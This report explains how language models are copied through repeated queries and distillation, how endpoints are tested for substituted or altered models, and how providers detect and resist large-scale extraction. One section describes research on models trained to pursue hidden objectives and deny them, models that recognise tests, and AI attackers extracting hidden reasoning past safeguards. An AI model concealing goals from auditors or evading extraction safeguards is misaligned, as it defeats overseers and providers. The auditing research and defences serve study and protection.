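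For an error of less than one percentage point with 95% confidence, t is 0.01 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,444.4

so 18,445 repeats are always enough. This is an upper limit that holds for every p. The usual approximation with a normal distribution gives about 9,600 repeats if p is 0.5, and about 1,800 if it is 0.05.

The formula does not include the model's size, but greater precision requires many more repeats. An estimate to within ten percentage points takes at most 185 repeats, while one to within a tenth of a point takes up to 1.8 million. The calculation assumes that the repeats are independent and that the model does not change between them. The repeats would not be independent if the provider stored its answers and sent them out again.

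An attacker can use the same repeats to estimate the probability of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about 76,000 repeats are enough to put every estimate within one percentage point of the true probability, at 95% confidence. But most tokens have a probability far below 1%, so an error of this size makes their estimates useless.

The probability of a whole answer is even harder to estimate, because a particular 200-word answer may never appear twice. The attacker can instead supply the beginning of an answer and estimate what comes next, one step at a time. For models of low rank, Liu and Moitra proved that an attacker can learn a close copy of the whole distribution from sampled continuations, without repeating every prompt.

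If the provider reports log probabilities, the attacker needs few repeated queries. One query returns up to 20 of these values, which would otherwise take thousands of samples to estimate, and the attacker repeats it only to average out small numerical variation.

### Randomness with and without a key

Randomised encryption also gives different outputs for the same input, but repeating a query does not help the attacker there. Suppose someone has the messages "yes" and "no" each encrypted 18,445 times with a scheme that uses random 128-bit starting values and is secure under chosen-plaintext attack. The two lists of ciphertexts almost certainly contain no repeats, and in each list, every bit of the ciphertext blocks is 1 about half the time. No efficient algorithm can reliably match the lists to the messages.

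If a language model answers "yes" to one question 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time, an attacker who asks each question 18,445 times learns both figures to within about a percentage point. These probabilities are the behaviour the attacker wants to copy. In encryption, by contrast, the frequencies of the ciphertexts reveal nothing useful, because only someone with the key can connect a ciphertext to its message.

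Sampling therefore increases the number of queries needed to copy a model but does not keep its behaviour secret. Many imitators don't need all the extra queries. They can train on one answer to each of many prompts, because random variation in individual answers tends to average out over the whole collection.

A provider could add randomness that averaging doesn't remove, such as the keyed noise that Boyle and colleagues use to conceal a model's hidden size. This is closer to cryptography than ordinary sampling is. But the noise must be small enough to keep the text useful, whereas a ciphertext can look completely random because its recipient has the key.

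### Whether providers serve the model they name

An attacker who collects answers for weeks also has to assume that they all come from the same model. Many companies sell access to open models such as Meta's Llama, and some alter them to save money, often by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits. Customers usually see only an endpoint, the address to which they send requests.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint's answers with answers from the weights that Meta had published:

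1. They took 20 to 25 prompts, such as the opening of a Wikipedia paragraph that the model had to continue.
2. They collected about ten answers per prompt from the endpoint and ten from Meta's weights, all at a temperature of 1.
3. They compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which both had the same character.
4. If answers from the same source matched each other clearly more often than answers from different sources did, they concluded that the two sources differed.

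Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed the test. In simulations where the researchers altered a model themselves, the test detected the change in a median of 77% of attempts, so it may have missed some altered endpoints. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes of this kind. Running the test once cost less than a dollar, even at the most expensive endpoint.

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. In one example, the models had to continue a paragraph about a book of interviews. All three answers shown from Perplexity named St. Martin's Press as the publisher and 1988 as the year, while those from Meta's weights varied. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and says the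 company learned of the results only when the paper came out.

A test can fail because of quantisation, a software bug or a different model altogether, and the failure alone does not show which.

Resellers have a stronger motive to cheat, since they can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. Zhou and colleagues point out that customers cannot verify what a reseller serves without some extra mechanism. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial services, which it calls shadow APIs. At one, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from the official models' answers to mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test would not prove a service honest, because the test covers only the prompts used.

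In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent test that needs only a few words per answer. They ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Language models pick some options more often than others, and these preferences differ from one model to another. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the results with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted source. For each question, they calculate how likely such a difference would be by chance, then combine the five results so that the strongest evidence counts most.

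The test was run on 16 models from ten families, with each model presented as each of the others. It clearly separated most pairs, including models from the same company. For the four models examined in more detail, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per run.

With fifty repeats, far fewer than 18,445, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an estimate of a single probability only to within about 19 percentage points. Recognising a model takes much less information than copying it.

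### Changes while the answers are being collected

An endpoint can also change after the attacker has started. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. These numbers always fluctuate a little, so they compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour periods and looked for jumps far outside the usual range.

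They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year.

The researchers could not confirm what had happened in each case. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Nebius AI, one of the two that declined, said it makes changes regularly.

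Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large marketplace returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method that doesn't need them. It uses the ties between tokens that make answers vary at temperature zero. Suppose "A" and "B" are almost equally likely to begin the reply to some prompt. Numerical noise then determines which one appears, and over many repeats both do. If someone alters the weights even slightly, one token usually becomes likely enough that the other stops appearing.

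Prompts of this kind were easy to find. The researchers sent random one-token prompts three times each and kept those that gave more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. So on most of these endpoints, even the first word of an answer can vary at temperature zero.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes, which occurred on 29 January, when the company began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. However, the two studies monitored different endpoints, and the later one chose mainly cheap ones, so the figures do not show that changes have become more common.

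Some changes in a model's answers are accidental. Chauvin and colleagues describe how faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 made some of Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A changed model sets an attacker back much less than a changed key. A new key makes every row of a codebook useless, while a slightly retrained model still names Paris as the capital of France and solves most equations in the same way. Old answers therefore remain useful for training an imitation, although the imitation may mix two versions of the model. A change in the model is more damaging to exact extraction, which combines precise measurements on the assumption that they all come from the same weights.

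### Hidden instructions and earlier messages

Zhou and colleagues describe how an application joins the developer's system prompt, the customer's messages, retrieved documents and the results of other programs into one sequence of tokens. The model computes its answer from the whole sequence, not just the customer's latest message, so a codebook would need a separate row for each possible sequence.

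The answer to "And what is its capital?" depends on whether the previous message was about Peru or Japan. A record that listed only the last message would appear to contain conflicting answers to the same question. If a customer could send only 1,000 different messages, a conversation could open in 1,000 ways, but there would be a billion possible conversations of three messages, even without counting the different replies in between.

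An attacker with direct access to a model can avoid much of this by starting a new conversation for every query and writing the system prompt themselves. In a finished application, the operator controls the system prompt and can change it at any time. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. The company blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The model's answers changed, but its weights may have stayed the same.

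Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a reseller has substituted another model or only changed the settings. Miao and colleagues found that a service supplying the right model can still fail their test if the reseller has changed the settings. The effect varied considerably between models and settings. Their test cannot determine from answers alone whether a difference comes from a substitute model, hidden instructions or an added search tool.

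### Searching for planted behaviour

Even if a model never changed and always gave the same answer to the same prompt, its recorded answers might not represent the unrecorded ones. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how well people can find hidden behaviour. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a secret objective, then asked four teams to discover it.

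The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents describing invented flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on the documents and also trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It then began to exploit others that were described only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

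The teams had three days and knew only that something was wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send queries and did not find the objective.

This fits the idea that questions and answers alone can miss important behaviour, but the evidence is weak. Only one team worked under the restriction, and it lacked both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered more. The training data included documents that described the flaws, and someone copying a commercial model would have nothing comparable.

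Queries did better in a larger experiment. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing the regulation of AI. The models did not admit to the behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent then investigated them with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use another language model to write a wide range of prompts. Tools for examining the model's internal workings sometimes helped, but less.

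The type of behaviour may account for part of the difference, since flattery can appear in almost any conversation, while a preference for chocolate appears only when someone asks for a recipe. In *AuditBench*, behaviours were also easier to find when models had learned them from documents rather than from example conversations, and harder to find when models had been further trained not to confess to them.

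Random queries are a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model behaves unusually on one prompt in 10,000, then 1,000 random prompts have less than a 10% chance of including one of them, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 prompts. An investigator who guesses the right topic may need only one. No feasible number of queries would find a backdoor that requires a secret digital signature.

Answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. Some models show signs of recognising tests. During evaluations in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. Miao and colleagues warn that a dishonest reseller might also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model, while ordinary customers get the substitute.

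## Reports of large-scale copying from deployed models

Since early 2026, American AI companies have reported that competitors, most of them Chinese, are collecting answers from the American models in bulk to train their own, a practice the companies call illicit or adversarial distillation. Their reports contain good evidence of the collecting, but much weaker evidence of how much it improved anyone's model. A company that runs a language model can count the requests it receives and sometimes work out who sent them, but it cannot see what happens to the answers afterwards.

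Google counted more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic published far larger numbers in February 2026. The same month, OpenAI sent the US Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying American models.

### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a request and its answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

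Anthropic directly observed variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The requests were concentrated on a few skills, such as programming and using software tools. Some were for Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, which helps with reinforcement learning.

Anthropic inferred who had sent the requests and expressed high confidence in its conclusions. It compared internet addresses and other details of the requests, and in some cases had information from other companies. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees, and others led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of the MiniMax traffic fitted that company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the MiniMax traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Anthropic described these kinds of evidence but did not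 publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about a larger campaign. Freifeld, citing the letter in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that the campaign had produced more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The Standard reports that it used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic blamed operators "affiliated with Alibaba and Alibaba Qwen", the company's AI lab. Each account sent an average of about 26 requests a day, no more than a busy programmer might send. A provider therefore has to look for accounts that behave alike, because few stand out individually.

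By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes these counts:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

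Alibaba's count and the June letter cover overlapping periods, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. Better detection may also explain part of the rise since February.

Some exchanges were not new training examples. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and falsely presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its research software.

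The counts may also be too low. According to Anthropic, some labs bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and those conversations would have looked like ordinary use at the time.

### The US government and OpenAI

The US government made similar accusations. In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of accounts, ASIS reported. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, Zhipu's name outside China. The agencies accuse these companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government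 awareness".

The agencies went further than the companies had, calling distillation the core of the six companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". They cited the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These indicate how much effort the six companies put into collecting answers, but not how much their models gained.

Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile with known dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, but GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after the period the agencies give. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the discrepancy, but not all of it.

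The advisory also differs from Anthropic's account. The agencies write that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic's report of the same month mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or its more restricted sister model, Mythos, and attributes the attempt on Fable to Zhipu. Anthropic reported only selected cases, so both accounts could be true, but the advisory gives no evidence that would show whether they are.

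On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the full reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they reply. This reasoning is more valuable than the answers, and customers see only a summary of it.

*OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the first activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users, but its count does not show how many of these attempts succeeded. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation.

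OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but was unsure whether all the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American agencies' advisory on 9 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained answers from OpenAI's models, so R1 may have gained some knowledge from those models indirectly. The denial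 does not cover Claude or the models DeepSeek trained later.

### How much of a codebook 151 million exchanges would fill

The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would be enough to complete the codebook of a cipher with 27-bit blocks, which has 134 million rows. They would fill about 3.5% of the codebook for KeeLoq, the car-key cipher with 32-bit blocks.

The 151 million exchanges would cover only a tiny fraction of the prompts a language model can receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible two-token prompts, and the exchanges would cover 1.5% of them. For ten-token prompts, the fraction covered would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴².

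Someone training an imitation model needs enough good examples of the skills they want, not answers to every possible prompt, which is why the requests concentrated on programming and reasoning. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to teach smaller models to reason. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February would make 16 training sets of that size, while the 150,000 it attributed to DeepSeek would make less than a fifth of one.

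This selectiveness also explains the companies' main safety concern. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. An imitation trained on answers to programming tasks may have no refusals in its training data, so it can acquire the skill without the restriction.

### What the later models owe to copying

In February, Anthropic wrote that the accused labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Anthropic can't establish this from its traffic records. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers and compare the results, but only the accused companies could do that.

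The collected exchanges probably contributed something to the companies' models. A company is unlikely to pay for millions of exchanges and not use them, and Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. In Alibaba's case, Anthropic states outright that the collected reasoning helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it does not explain how it knows this or estimate how much the models improved.

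Anthropic also reports that, in its own experiments, distillation brought large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The gains extended to dangerous biological and cyber skills that hardly appeared in the examples. This fits the controlled experiments in which models learned general methods from worked solutions. The collected exchanges could therefore improve a model substantially, but the effect would depend on how good the model already was and what else its developer trained it on.

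It is hard to judge from the volume of data alone how much these exchanges could affect a model. If the average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 150 billion tokens, or about 1% of the more than 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. But developers usually add examples like these late in training, when a relatively small amount of data can greatly change what a model does.

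OpenAI measured one part of the effect, the value of seeing a model's full reasoning instead of a summary. It published the experiment in November in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), gives the details:

1. A model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra carried out programming tasks and defensive cybersecurity tasks.
2. OpenAI trained two copies of a single smaller model on the results. One copy learned from the summaries that customers see, and the other from the full reasoning.
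3. Both copies then had a small amount of reinforcement learning.
4. Both took two cybersecurity tests, with different limits on how much they could write before answering.

| Test and writing limit | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, about 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, about 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |

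The copy trained on full reasoning did clearly better than the copy trained on summaries when the output limit was high. It did worse when the limit was low, perhaps because it had learned to reason at greater length. Before reinforcement learning, the copy trained on summaries scored 1.5% on SEC-bench Pro and the copy trained on full reasoning scored 13.3%, but reinforcement learning closed much of that gap.

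Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to make copying less effective without preventing it. Both copies learned from the larger model, so the comparison does not show how much distillation adds in total.

### Detection and hidden reasoning

In response, providers look for groups of accounts that behave alike, check more carefully who is opening an account, show summaries instead of full reasoning, and share their findings with one another. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also use separate programs, called classifiers, to try to recognise requests for hidden reasoning.

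OpenAI tested its new safeguards with six AI models acting as attackers, which saw only what a customer would see and adapted to the responses. Attempts to extract the reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

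The attackers could adapt, so this is a better test than the original tests of output rounding and TraintoDefend, the defences for small networks. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and changed both the model and the safeguards. Even with a very low success rate, a persistent attacker can still succeed sometimes. At the rates in this test, 16,000 attempts would succeed about 8,640 times against the older model and 32 times against the newer one.

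Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimates from real traffic that the amount of data collected fell by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic calls this early evidence. It can count only the extraction it recognises, so the fall would look larger than it was if some copying had moved to a route Anthropic had not noticed.

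Stronger safeguards at one company can also send copiers to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its employees judged that those models had weaker safeguards.

### Costs to other users

Some of these measures make the services worse for legitimate customers. Anthropic says it mistakenly blocks under 0.1% of legitimate requests. It charges for blocked requests, and some developers have had to change their software. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's document does not include a corresponding error rate.

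Under OpenAI's new rules, a program that edits or shortens the earlier part of a conversation loses the reasoning that came after it. The model must then redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and sometimes produces a worse answer. Developers can avoid this by only adding to the end of a conversation or by using OpenAI's own tool to shorten it.

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to supervise AI agents. He argues that the written reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding it can let a bad process run longer before anyone notices. A summary may preserve some of these signs, but the customer cannot tell what it leaves out.

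Researchers are likely to have more trouble than most customers, because testing whether a model's outputs are repeatable, or whether a provider has altered the model, means sending the same prompts repeatedly, much as a distiller does. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups.

The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which could affect research too. If a provider did this to a researcher by mistake, the researcher might publish measurements that don't describe the model other customers use.

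### The legal position in late 2026

Providers' most straightforward legal claim is breach of contract. Anthropic's February report describes the campaigns as violations of its terms of service. OpenAI's usage policies, revised on 20 November, now forbid customers to use its models or their outputs to create, grade or select training data for a competing model. They also explicitly prohibit attempts to extract protected reasoning, and they apply even to someone who collects the material for others without training a model. Companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models need its approval. A provider can enforce such terms by closing accounts, but suing a foreign company that used false names is much harder.

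Trade-secret law might protect hidden reasoning better than it protects answers. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It prohibits acquiring such information by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. Opening accounts under false identities could count as misrepresentation. A provider would struggle to argue that an answer it sends to any paying customer is a secret, but it could more easily argue this about the full reasoning, which it withholds.

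In June, US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026). In November, OpenAI supported legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign groups that extract capabilities from American models. OpenAI and Anthropic also favour export controls on advanced chips, and Anthropic argues that these controls would limit distillation as well as ordinary training. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions.
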